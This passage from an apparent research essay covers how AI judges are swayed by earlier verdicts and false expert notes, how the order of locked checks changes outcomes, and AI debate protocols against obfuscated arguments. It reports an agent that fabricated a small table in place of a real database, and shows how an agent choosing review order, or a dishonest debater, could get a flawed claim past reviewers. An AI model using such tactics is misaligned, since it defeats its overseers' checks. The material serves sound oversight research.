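A judge may also see earlier verdicts on unrelated items. To save money, many systems send a series of items through one conversation, so the model rereads its previous answers each time. Temkit (2026) calls the resulting change in its verdicts the accumulated message effect in *AMEL*.

Temkit tested 12 models on 63 yes-or-no items, which asked whether some code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged each item in a new conversation, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were mostly "no", mostly "yes" or evenly mixed. The final data contain 84,088 calls.

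Earlier answers in the conversation shifted the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average, according to Temkit's summary. The model's most common answer changed in 15.3 percent of the combinations tested. The average shift was 13.5 points where the model's answers had varied most in a new conversation, and 4.1 points where it had always given the same answer. Fifty earlier answers had no more effect than five. Temkit didn't test fewer than five, so a single earlier verdict might be enough to cause the shift.

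It is less clear which way the judges moved. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", but the paper's figures suggest a drift towards "yes". Its formula measures the change in answers that match the history. These fell by 11 points after mostly-"no" histories, so "no" became less common, and rose by 5 points after mostly-"yes" histories, so "yes" became more common. A separate probe of GPT-4.1 Nano supports this reading. The model gave "yes" a probability of only 13 percent on the code items in a new conversation, and that probability rose after both kinds of history. The judges may have become more lenient after a run of judging, whatever their earlier verdicts. If so, the average fall in "no" was nearer nine points than five, because the figure of five comes from adding shifts with opposite signs.

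Judging earlier items seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. On the code items, an evenly mixed history of 50 judgements shifted GPT-4.1 Nano by 30 points, while 50 trivia questions shifted it by 5. For Llama 3.2 3B, the shifts were 45 and 18 points.

Missing answers make the overall size of the effect uncertain. About 7 percent of responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", often because the model gave a conditional answer. Temkit measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, which divides the average shift by the spread of the shifts, and found a value of −0.17. In a sensitivity analysis, Temkit filled in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways, which gave values of −0.025 and −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, but the range includes an effect close to zero.

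Anchoring and the accumulated message effect can occur separately. An anchor is a verdict on the same text, and the judge can inherit an error from it. In Temkit's test, the judge changed its answers even though the earlier verdicts were correct and concerned other items. In the chain model, an anchor mainly affects *s*, while a run of verdicts affects *e* for everything the judge reviews in that conversation. The two effects also differed by task, with code review the least affected in the anchoring experiment and the most affected in Temkit's.

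A designer may therefore need two precautions. The first is to hide the verdict on B from the reviewer of B-C, which removes the anchor. The second is to start a new conversation for each pair, because a model that reviews all four pairs of the hospital report in one conversation can still see its earlier answers. Temkit recommends this when mistakes would have serious consequences. A new conversation won't necessarily make the judge better at finding faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a model reviewed 30 pieces of work containing 150 known errors. Its F1 score was 28.6 percent in a new session and 27.1 percent in the conversation where the work was produced, which is not a significant difference.

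### Judges that gather their own evidence

The judges in these experiments could only read what was in the prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that can check the facts ignore a colleague's mistake. Its four AI judges could run code, query databases and open files. They had to decide whether another AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records into a database, sorting files or fixing software. Automatic checks determined the correct verdicts.

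Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the majority result counted as its verdict. The researchers then repeated the assessment, adding one sentence to tell the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The expert's reported verdict was therefore correct only when the judge's original verdict had been wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Right verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
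|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% |

The most accurate judge was also the easiest to mislead. Sonnet's low figure may be partly because Sonnet had produced the work in two of the five datasets. The rates varied between tasks, from 3 percent for Sonnet on software fixes to 77 percent for Qwen on one set of database tasks, although the 77 percent figure is based on only 47 items.

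In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted the records, checked several of them and concluded that the work was correct. It still gave the work a failing verdict, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of three AI models classified the harmful reversals, and judged that 75 percent of Opus's and 67 percent of Sonnet's were of this kind, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. Telling such a judge to investigate more may not help. Both Claude judges were more likely to reverse a correct verdict after a longer investigation, though perhaps only because difficult cases take longer.

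Other reversals happened because the judge skipped a check. An agent that was supposed to analyse a company database with about 240,000 current salaries made up a 12-row table and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables, discovered the substitution and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note saying the work was complete, it never queried them and gave 95. The hospital's missing patients could go unnoticed in the same way, because a reviewer who knows that the data-cleaning step has passed has less reason to count the rows.

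On four of the five datasets, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did. On the file-sorting tasks, for example, false reports of failure overturned 50 percent of correct verdicts and false reports of success overturned 18 percent. This is somewhat reassuring for a review in parts, where wrong acceptances do the most damage. But on the fifth dataset, software fixes, false reports of success overturned more correct verdicts, 36 percent compared with 21 percent.

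The wording of the note made a large difference. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 read failed work and marked which types of error it contained. Given a note that every type was present, the judge marked 80 percent of the types it had previously left unmarked when the note cited a domain expert, but only 38 percent when it cited an earlier AI judge. In another comparison, stating that the errors were present had an effect of 65 percent, while asking the judge to verify them had an effect of only 22 percent. A reviewer who doubts the hospital's row count would therefore do better to write "check the row count" than "the row count is wrong".

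Weak notes still had some effect. When the note came from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished, it overturned an average of 11 percent of correct verdicts across the judges and datasets, compared with 31 percent for the confident expert note.

Brown and colleagues also tried four remedies on Sonnet. The best, a one-line instruction to treat any earlier review as unreliable, lowered the rate of harmful reversals from 18 to 5 percent and the rate of helpful ones from 30 to 12 percent. They conclude that such remedies remove more benefit than harm, which is true in percentage points. But the instruction removed 72 percent of the harmful reversals and 60 percent of the helpful ones, so the judge became slightly more selective about which earlier reviews it followed.

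### When an earlier verdict helps

About a third of the helpful reversals were real improvements in the review, because the note prompted a check that the judge had skipped. In one case, an agent claimed that a director's published list of favourite films included *Fanny and Alexander*, but the page with the list was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film was not on the list and correctly failed the work.

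The experiment also understates how useful an ordinary earlier verdict might be. Its note always contradicted the judge, so with Opus it was true only 24 percent of the time. A real reviewer would usually be right more often. Suppose an earlier verdict influences the judge as much as the expert note did, has no effect when the two agree, and errs independently of the judge. Showing it would then make Opus more accurate overall if the verdict is right more than 66 percent of the time, based on the counts that Brown and colleagues report. The threshold is 62 percent for GPT-OSS, 57 percent for Qwen and 49 percent for Sonnet.

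An independent reviewer as accurate as Opus would raise Opus's accuracy by about five points. A second copy of Opus would raise it much less, because the two copies would share many errors. Even if showing a judge earlier verdicts raises accuracy on average, it makes a wrong verdict more likely to go uncorrected at the next check.

Evidence also comes from human reviewers in English breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms and, at some centres, the second can see the first's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared these practices across 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no need for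 a recall, the second reader recalled 2.3 percent of women whether or not the decision was visible.

So the human second readers followed a first reader's decision to recall a woman somewhat more often when they could see it, but seeing a decision not to recall did not make them less alert. The study was observational, and the centres may have differed in other ways. First readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women when second readers could not see their decisions. Cancer detection rates were similar whether or not second readers could see the first decision.

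Showing the evidence behind a verdict may be safer than showing the verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked sentences written by Google's Gemini model with help from an AI fact-checker. When they saw the fact-checker's label, confidence and explanation, they relied on the fact-checker too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong.

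These gains came from the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. It judged 60.5 percent of them correctly, while people working without help reached 71.3 percent by majority vote. The researchers used the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI verdicts for the other 1,638. Giving people the evidence raised the combined accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and by then the more leading kinds of help had become harmful.

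Showing a judge more than one answer may also weaken the influence of an earlier verdict. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two candidate answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not a significant change.

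Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that earlier scores might also help human raters whose judgements are noisy. Someone who is unsure what deserves a 3 could use an earlier 3 as a reference. In the study they cite for this, *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), AI models predicted how young smokers would rate messages about quitting. The best models predicted 45 to 49 percent of ratings exactly when they had a person's profile and seven earlier ratings, compared with at most 39 percent without those ratings. This shows that past ratings help to predict a person's future ones, but the study did not test whether people rate more accurately after seeing an earlier score.

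If a judge decides before seeing an earlier verdict, the review gets an independent verdict and can still use the earlier one. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI judges, in which they rate an answer without its context and then report whether the context changes their rating. In that study, information about peers had moved different judges in opposite directions, so a designer could not apply one standard correction to all of them. In the hospital review, the reviewer of B-C would reject B because of the missing patients before learning that a colleague had accepted it. Even if she then deferred to the colleague, her objection would remain on record for someone else to follow up. But she would have to judge B from scratch, which locked verdicts were meant to avoid.

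## How the order of checks changes the result

When each new verdict has to fit the locked ones, the order in which reviewers take the questions can change the result. This is called *path-dependence*. It happened with the three reports about patient lists, where the reviewers always rejected the report they judged last. It can also happen without a loop of overlapping checks, and even when the reviewers are careful.

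In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002, published as a journal article in 2004), the philosopher Christian List worked out exactly when the order of decisions changes the result. His examples come from courts and governments, which often have to honour their earlier decisions, but the rule he studied is the same as locking earlier verdicts in a review.

In the model, a judge considers a list of linked claims one at a time. Her initial view of each claim is the verdict she would give if she considered it alone. If the claims she has already accepted settle the new one, she follows them. Otherwise, she follows her initial view. Either way, the verdict is final. The judge can also be a group whose initial views come from votes, or a review team in which a different person judges each part.

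Whether order matters depends on two properties of the initial views:

- They are *consistent* if all the claims the judge is inclined to accept could be true together.
- They are *deductively closed* if she is also inclined to accept every claim on the list that follows from those.

List's first result is that if a judge's initial views are inconsistent, there is some claim she accepts in one order and rejects in another. This strong path-dependence never happens if her views are consistent. If they are consistent but not closed, a weaker kind remains, in which she accepts a claim in one order and doesn't accept it in another. If they are consistent and closed, every order gives the same result.

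List's second proof concerns groups. If judges may hold any coherent combination of views, all judges count equally, and the group must reach a verdict on every claim, then no rule for combining their votes claim by claim can guarantee the same result whatever order the claims are taken in.

His third result is that path-dependence makes manipulation possible. Whoever sets the agenda can manipulate the outcome by choosing the order, and a judge can sometimes do so by voting against her real opinion.

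The final verdicts don't show whether the order of checks changed the result. Locking always makes them consistent, because the judge never accepts a claim that contradicts an earlier verdict.

### Three coherent judges and three outcomes

Three judges vote on *p* ("the cleaned data are right"), on *q* ("waits fell"), and on the conditional "if *p* then *q*". In List's logic, the conditional is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false.

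| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Judge 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| Judge 3 | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept | accept | reject |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts *p* and the conditional, which together imply *q*, and still rejects *q*. If the judges keep each majority verdict fixed, the first two verdicts always determine the third.

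| Order | First two verdicts | Forced verdict | Whose view this matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, conditional, *q* | accept *p*, accept the conditional | accept *q* | Judge 1 |
| *p*, *q*, conditional | accept *p*, reject *q* | reject the conditional | Judge 2 |
| Conditional, *q*, *p* | accept the conditional, reject *q* | reject *p* | Judge 3 |

Swapping the first two questions doesn't change the result, so the table covers all six orders. Whoever sets the order decides which judge wins. An AI agent that chose when to submit each part of its work could have similar power over its reviewers.

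Fixing the order in advance removes that power, but a judge may still gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose the judges vote on *p* first, then the conditional, then *q*. Judge 3 thinks waits did not fall, but if everyone votes honestly, the locked verdicts on *p* and the conditional will force the group to accept that they did. She believes the conditional, but if she votes against it, the majority rejects it and then has to reject *q* as well. List proves that when every order gives the same result, no single judge can gain from such a vote under majority rule, provided she prefers results closer to her own views.

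The problem also disappears if an odd number of judges can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle, whose views are coherent. The three judges here can't be lined up this way, because each is alone on one claim and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

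### One judge with a pass mark

A single judge can have the same problem even if her beliefs are perfectly coherent. Suppose she gives *p* a probability of 0.7, the conditional 0.7 and *q* 0.45. These numbers are possible together:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| *p* and *q* are both true | 0.40 |
| *p* is true and *q* is false | 0.30 |
| *p* is false and *q* is true | 0.05 |
| *p* and *q* are both false | 0.25 |

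The conditional is false only in the second case, so its probability is 0.7. If the judge accepts every claim with a probability above 0.5 and rejects the rest, she accepts *p* and the conditional but rejects *q*. These are the same inconsistent verdicts that the three judges reach by majority vote, and the inconsistency comes entirely from turning probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts.

When she takes *q* last, the lock makes her accept it, though she thinks it is probably false. That order still gives the best chance that all three verdicts are right, at 40 percent, compared with 30 percent if she takes the conditional last and 25 percent if she takes *p* last. But the other two orders both reject *q*, and she thinks there is a 55 percent chance that rejecting it is right. The best order for someone who will reuse every verdict can therefore be wrong for a hospital that cares only about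 the headline.

A higher pass mark prevents the contradiction. If *k* claims can't all be true together, their probabilities add up to at most *k* − 1, so they can't all be above (*k* − 1)/*k*. For three claims, a pass mark of two thirds is enough. List proves a similar result for votes. Judges deciding *m* different questions avoid inconsistency if they accept a claim only when more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of them support it. With 100 questions, more than 99 percent of the judges must support each accepted claim.

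Strict pass marks leave many questions undecided, and the weaker kind of path-dependence can remain. With a pass mark of two thirds, the single judge accepts *p* and the conditional, but neither *q* nor its opposite is probable enough to accept. She therefore leaves *q* open if she checks it first, but must accept it if she checks it last, because her earlier verdicts are locked and together imply *q*.

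### Overruling a unanimous view

In the three-judge example, the forced verdict always had at least one supporter, but in another of List's examples it can have none. Three ministers vote on spending more on education, health and defence, and on raising taxes. Each supports a different two of the three spending increases and opposes the tax rise, and all agree that making all three increases would require a tax rise. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, approve the first two spending increases and have to reject the third. If they vote on taxes last, each spending increase passes by two votes to one, and they have to accept a tax rise that none of them wants.

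Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, worked out when this can happen. Call a set of verdicts a minimal conflict if they can't all be right together but any smaller selection of them can. For majority votes with locking, the size of the largest minimal conflict decides what can go wrong:

- With two verdicts, order never matters.
- With three, order can matter, but at least one judge supports every forced verdict.
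- With four or more, some orders can overrule a view that every judge holds.

Any two majorities share at least one judge, but three may have no judge in common. If two majority verdicts together imply a third, a judge who is in both majorities accepts both verdicts and, being consistent, also accepts the third.

Suppose three reviewers all think that a hospital's chart is misleading. The first blames the cleaning script, the second blames the analysis and the third blames the plotting. Each step passes by two votes to one. If the reviewers lock those verdicts before they vote on the chart, they have to accept a chart that all three think is misleading.

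Nehring and colleagues prove that for some kinds of decision, such as ranking options or sorting items into groups, a carefully designed order always respects unanimous views. For other kinds, no such order exists. Reviewers who collect all their votes before locking anything can more simply lock the unanimous verdicts first. These verdicts can't conflict, because each judge holds all of them. However, judging every claim first gives up most of the saving from locking.

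### Taking the order as given

Peleg and Zamir (2017), in *Sequential aggregation of judgments*, are more positive about the same procedure. They don't require the same result in every order, because a parliament or committee usually has to deal with issues as they arrive. They also relax List's condition that the group's initial view of a claim depends only on what the judges think of that claim. They allow the verdict to depend also on the judges' views of earlier issues that are relevant to it.

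They prove that, for a fixed order, majority voting with locking is the only procedure that always gives complete and consistent verdicts and meets five further conditions:

- All judges count equally.
- Adding issues at the end of the list doesn't change the earlier verdicts.
- If a judge switches to the winning side and her views stay coherent, that side still wins.
- If the earlier verdicts leave an issue open, the procedure treats acceptance and rejection alike, except in a tie.
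- A verdict depends only on the earlier verdicts and the current votes, and not on how the earlier votes were split.

The last condition makes sense for a parliament that can't reargue every old vote, but it is harder to defend in a review, because a verdict that passed by one vote binds later reviewers as firmly as a unanimous one.

Peleg and Zamir accept that a different order can give a different result, and that voters can still gain by voting dishonestly. In their example, three judges decide whether a contract is valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether he is liable. By law, he is liable only if the contract is valid and he broke it. If the judges vote in that order, the majority verdicts make him liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. A judge who considers the contract invalid can prevent this by dishonestly voting that the defendant didn't break it.

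Their theorem therefore supports locking verdicts when a group has a good reason for the order in which it decides them. They consider it natural to decide validity before breach in the contract case, and the equivalent in a review would be to judge premises before conclusions. But the theorem is about combining opinions fairly and consistently, and a fair procedure can still produce a false verdict if the opinions are mistaken.

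### When any order works

*On the Complexity of Local Distributed Graph Problems* (Ghaffari, Kuhn and Maus, 2016) studies tasks that can be completed in any order. It defines a *sequential local algorithm*, which goes through the points of a network one at a time. At each point, the algorithm uses only information from the surrounding neighbourhood, including any decisions already made there, to make a permanent decision. It has to work for every possible order. This resembles a series of local checks whose verdicts are kept fixed.

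A standard example is colouring a network so that neighbouring points have different colours. If no point has more than *d* neighbours, *d* + 1 colours are enough whatever order the points are coloured in, because a point's neighbours can rule out at most *d* colours. On a path, each point has at most two neighbours, so three colours always work.

When neighbouring points must have different colours and only two colours are available, the order of colouring can determine whether an algorithm succeeds. On a path of three points, the two ends must have the same colour and the middle point the other one. An algorithm that goes from left to right will always manage this. If it starts with the ends and makes one red and the other blue, no colour is left for the middle. Both colours were reasonable choices when the algorithm made them, since the ends aren't neighbours. On a longer path, the ends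 may be too far apart for a local view to include both.

Eugene Freuder's *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (1982) helps to explain the difference. It gives a condition under which a search can settle items one at a time without undoing a choice. The condition depends on the width of the order, which is the largest number of earlier items that directly constrain a new one. When the path is coloured from left to right, the width is 1, because each new point has at most one coloured neighbour, so two colours always leave one free. When the ends are coloured first, the middle point has two coloured neighbours and the width is 2. The search is then sure to finish without undoing a choice only if any two colours at the ends leave one free for the middle, which requires three colours.

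For a review, this suggests ordering the checks so that few locked verdicts constrain each new one. It also suggests giving reviewers a wider view if they can decide only once. Ghaffari and colleagues prove that an algorithm can replace several passes over a network with a single pass that reads further. For example, one pass that reads up to *r* + 2*t* steps away can replace a first pass that reads up to *r* steps away and a second that reads up to *t*.

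Tasks that work in any order also need less waiting. According to *Invitation to Local Algorithms* (2024), if a sequential local algorithm can solve a problem by looking a certain distance, an algorithm that decides all points at once can solve it by looking only moderately further. (The extra factor grows like a power of the logarithm of the network's size.)

But a review can finish with verdicts that fit together and are still wrong, because the facts determine which verdicts are right. The colouring algorithm has many right answers, since any colouring in which neighbours differ is correct.

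### Three ways to order the hospital review

The obvious order is to judge premises first, but a designer might prefer to start with the verdicts reviewers are most certain about, or with the parts that most other parts depend on. The following comparison uses invented numbers.

The fault is in part A, the cleaning script, and makes all five parts wrong. A reviewer who is free to question everything has a 60 percent chance of noticing the problem in A, 40 percent in B, 30 percent in C, 10 percent in D and 5 percent in E. These chances are independent between reviewers. If the part before hers has a verdict, a reviewer has to follow it. Nobody can change a verdict, and it binds only the parts that depend on it. Reviewers usually feel most certain about the chart, C, because they only have to compare it with a list of numbers, followed by B, and then A, D and E.

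| Order | Headline claim (D) rejected | Fault noticed in at least one part |
|---|---|---|
| Premises first: A, B, C, D, E | 60% | 60% |
| Most direct dependents first: B, A, C, D, E | 40% | 76% |
| Most certain first: C, B, A, D, E | 30% | 83% |
| Conclusions first: E, D, C, B, A | 10% | 86% |

When premises are checked first, only the reviewer of A can catch the fault, because later reviewers must accept her verdict. The other orders let more reviewers judge without being bound by an earlier verdict, so someone is more likely to notice a problem. But by then the review may already have accepted the parts that matter. In the most-certain-first order, the verdict on the chart settles the claim, and rejecting the script afterwards doesn't change it.

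"Most depended-on first" can mean two things. If the designer counts indirect dependents, it is a version of premises first, because everything that depends on a part also depends on that part's premises. It only adds a rule for ordering parts that don't depend on each other. If the designer counts only direct dependents, a part can come before its own premise. The second row of the table shows a case where the averages in B also feed a cost table and a staffing plan, so B has three direct dependents and A has one.

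Relying on certainty is risky because a reviewer may feel sure of a part for the wrong reason. The chart is easy to check because the reviewer only has to compare it with the averages, but for the same reason the check reveals little about the patients. If an AI agent were trying to get its claim accepted and could choose the order, it would do best to have the claim reviewed before anything the claim depends on. In this example, that would lower the chance of rejection from 60 to 10 percent.

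Checking premises first isn't always best, though. If the fault were easier to notice in the averages than in the script, and the chances for A and B were swapped, the claim would be rejected 40 percent of the time when the review started with A and 60 percent when it started with B. An early, unconstrained look at the part where the fault is easiest to see helps most, but the designer may not know which part that is.

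A review can avoid the choice by judging the claims first and combining the verdicts afterward. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which a program first gives each claim a local verdict of refuted, unverified, partial or verified. Each intermediate claim then takes the weakest verdict among its own and those of the claims it depends on. If the local verdicts are all fresh, the order they arrive in doesn't change the result. This method would reject D unless the reviewers of A, B, C and D all missed the fault, so its rejection rate with the invented numbers would be 85 percent.

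This requires extra work to reach new verdicts, and when a claim is wrongly rejected, the rule passes that rejection down the graph. The system exempts the final claim from the rule and tests that claim against the original task's requirements, because an error in one step removes support for a conclusion but doesn't prove it false.

### What experiments have varied

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary the order of checks that depend on one another. The comparison above therefore uses only logic and invented numbers, and nobody has measured how often the order of checks changes the result of real reviews.

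Xie and Alanwar ran the closest experiment, in which they varied the order of unrelated items. In List's model, order can't matter for claims that have no logical connection, so any effect of order in this experiment must come from how language models judge. They gave five small models 2,000 online comments to rate for harm and 2,000 short student answers to grade. Sorting the items into new random batches of 25 changed 11 to 22 percent of the decisions. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items changed at most 8.4 percent.

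Most of the changes, between 62 and 80 percent, came from the order of the other items in the batch. When the researchers kept an item in place and shuffled most of the others, 4 percent of decisions changed for items in first place and 10 to 12 percent for items in the other places they tested. The model judged the first item before it had written any other verdict. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions, so the verdicts themselves had an effect. Temkit, by contrast, found that the position of the one-sided answers in a conversation made no difference.

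These changes would barely have shown up in an ordinary accuracy test, because agreement with human labels, measured by AUC, was at most 0.033 lower in batches than when the model judged each item alone. Larger models were somewhat more stable, with 6 to 15 percent of decisions changing. Taking a majority vote over nine orders of the same batch removed less than half of the changes, partly because the same 24 other items were still in the prompt.

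If related checks shared a prompt, this effect could add to the logical effect in List's model. A judge might form a different initial view of B because of its position among the checks, and locking the verdict on B would then pass that difference on to C, D and E.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) varied the order of the verdict and the justification, which depend on each other, within a single fact-check. Writing the justification first raised accuracy from 69.7 to 72.5 percent for LLaMA 3.1 and from 86.2 to 89.0 percent for LLaDA, but lowered it from 89.5 to 88.0 percent for Qwen3. LLaDA, which refines its whole answer gradually instead of writing it word by word, settled on a verdict within the first few steps whichever order the prompt specified. Telling a single model to assess the premises before the conclusion therefore doesn't guarantee that it reaches its judgments in that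 order.

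## Passing on probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts

A judge with coherent beliefs can contradict herself when she has to turn each probability into a yes-or-no verdict. If she passed on the probabilities instead, that contradiction would disappear, and later reviewers would know how much doubt to carry forward. For example, the reviewer of the hospital's cleaning script could record that the script is 90 percent likely to be right.

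But passing on probabilities requires a way to ensure that reviewers report their estimates honestly, and small errors in many estimates can add up to a large error in the conclusion. The most developed work on both problems is the theory of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a human judges the outcome.

### Recursive debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In each round of *recursive debate*, the debaters break the disputed claim into smaller claims and continue with only one of them. The last claim is simple enough for the human to judge.

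*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large software change. A second system, acting as critic, claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing through it. The critic disputes one step, a library call, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the installed version differs from the documentation. The human now only has to look up which version is installed, without needing to understand the rest of the code.

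An AI system may reach an answer in a few steps even when an explanation a person could follow would be far too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that recursive debate tries to avoid this problem by exploring only a limited path through the explanation. The human makes a single local check, so the method works only if the path leads to the flaw.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

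*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number *x* is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that *x* is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor.

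Both debaters can run the fast test, so both know that one of the ten claims is false. The honest debater can't tell which one without finding the factor, which is practically impossible. It can only pick a range at random, and the dishonest debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of having picked the range containing the factor every time. Otherwise, the human checks a range that contains no factor and sides with the dishonest debater.

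Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that amount to a search for factors. They worried more about the physics debates, where, as far as they could tell, every question they studied allowed a dishonest argument that looked just like an honest one.

They also give a recipe for defending any false claim *F* in formal logic. The debater picks a statement *A* that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and argues for two steps, "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The second step is false if *A* is true, and the first is false if *A* is false. The debater then splits each step in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps and exactly one is false, so checking a random step finds nothing wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

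Honest arguments can be as long and fragile as obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest physics arguments and reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step to favour the honest side. Nearly every step of an obfuscated argument passes inspection, as every step of an honest one does.

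One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument, as an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras does, but this loses most of the reduction in work. For example, a system that had written some software would need to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Prover-estimator debate

The newer protocol keeps the recursion but doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. One AI system, the *prover*, argues for an answer, and the other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised in July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

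1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a random yes or no with that probability, and the prover gets a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
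3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account how the earlier subclaims turned out.
4. The protocol draws a random true or false for each subclaim with those probabilities. A fixed rule combines the draws into a result for the current claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how well it predicted the direction of the estimator's error.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats from step 2.
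6. After the last split, the prover again says which way the estimator's probability errs, and a human judges the one remaining claim.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If *p* is the estimator's earlier probability and *z* is the result (1 for true, 0 for false), the prover's reward in a round is

ρ^(−*k*) × *a* × (*z* − *p*),

where *a* is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The number *k* counts down from *d*, the number of splits, to 0 for the human judgement. Since ρ is normally greater than 1, later rounds count for more. (Here ρ measures how much errors can grow, and is not a correlation as it was in the discussion of overlap.)

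For example, suppose the estimator gave a claim 80 percent, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 50 percent. A prover that said "too high" gains an average of 0.3 times the weight for that round. So the protocol compares the estimator's probabilities with one another in every round but the last, and uses human judgement only in the last. In that round, the prover also has to supply evidence for the last claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to the path the debate took.

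In the prime-number example, an honest estimator gives "*x* is prime" a probability of 0. With no information about which range contains the factor, it gives each of the ten claims 90 percent. Whichever range the prover picks, the claim is true nine times in ten, which makes the estimate 10 points too low, and false one time in ten, which makes it 90 points too high. These errors average to zero, so the prover gains nothing by predicting that the estimate is too high or too low.

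The estimator also has to take earlier answers into account. If it treated the ten claims as independent, the probability that all ten were true would be 0.9^10, or 35 percent. This would contradict its estimate of 0 for the main claim, and the prover could exploit the contradiction. Instead, it can assign a probability of 1 to the tenth range containing a factor if the first nine contain none. Barnes and Christiano had already proposed such conditional answers for their own debates.

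### How fast errors can grow

A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if small errors about the subclaims cause an error at most ρ times as large about the claim itself. More exactly, if the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability these estimates imply for the main claim must be within ρε of the truth, no matter which errors occur together.

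If a claim needs all *q* of its subclaims, then ρ = *q*. In the worst case, the estimator's probabilities imply that no two subclaims are false together, so the errors add up. With five subclaims and an error of 1 percent on each, the main claim can be off by 5 percent. If each subclaim in turn needs five others, an error of 1 percent at the bottom can become 25 percent after two levels. The hospital's report is fragile in this way because its recommendation needs every part to be sound. Unlike the chain model, which described how often errors carry over, ρ limits how much they can grow.

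Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a conclusion that rests on a majority of studies, where ρ = 4. This is the value if, for example, eight of 12 studies really support the conclusion. At least two of the eight have to go wrong before the majority is lost. If each has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the average number that do is 0.08, so the chance that two or more go wrong is at most 4 percent. A conclusion that needed all 12 studies would have ρ = 12.

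The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem failed because these can be badly wrong even when the overall probabilities are nearly right. Suppose all 12 studies are sound, but an estimator gives the first a 1 percent chance of being wrong and treats all the others as wrong if the first is. Its overall probability that any given study is sound is 99 percent, only 1 point too low. But its probability that the others are sound, given that the first is wrong, is 0 percent, which is as far from the truth as possible.

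The first definition considered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right, so it ignored the estimator in this example and allowed ρ to be below 1, as if errors could shrink at every level. The revised definition uses *marginal* (overall) probabilities, so it includes the case where everything fails together. In the example, the conclusion is off by 1 percent, as is each study. More generally, ρ can't be below 1 if any combination of wrong subclaims can change the conclusion.

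### What the protocol guarantees

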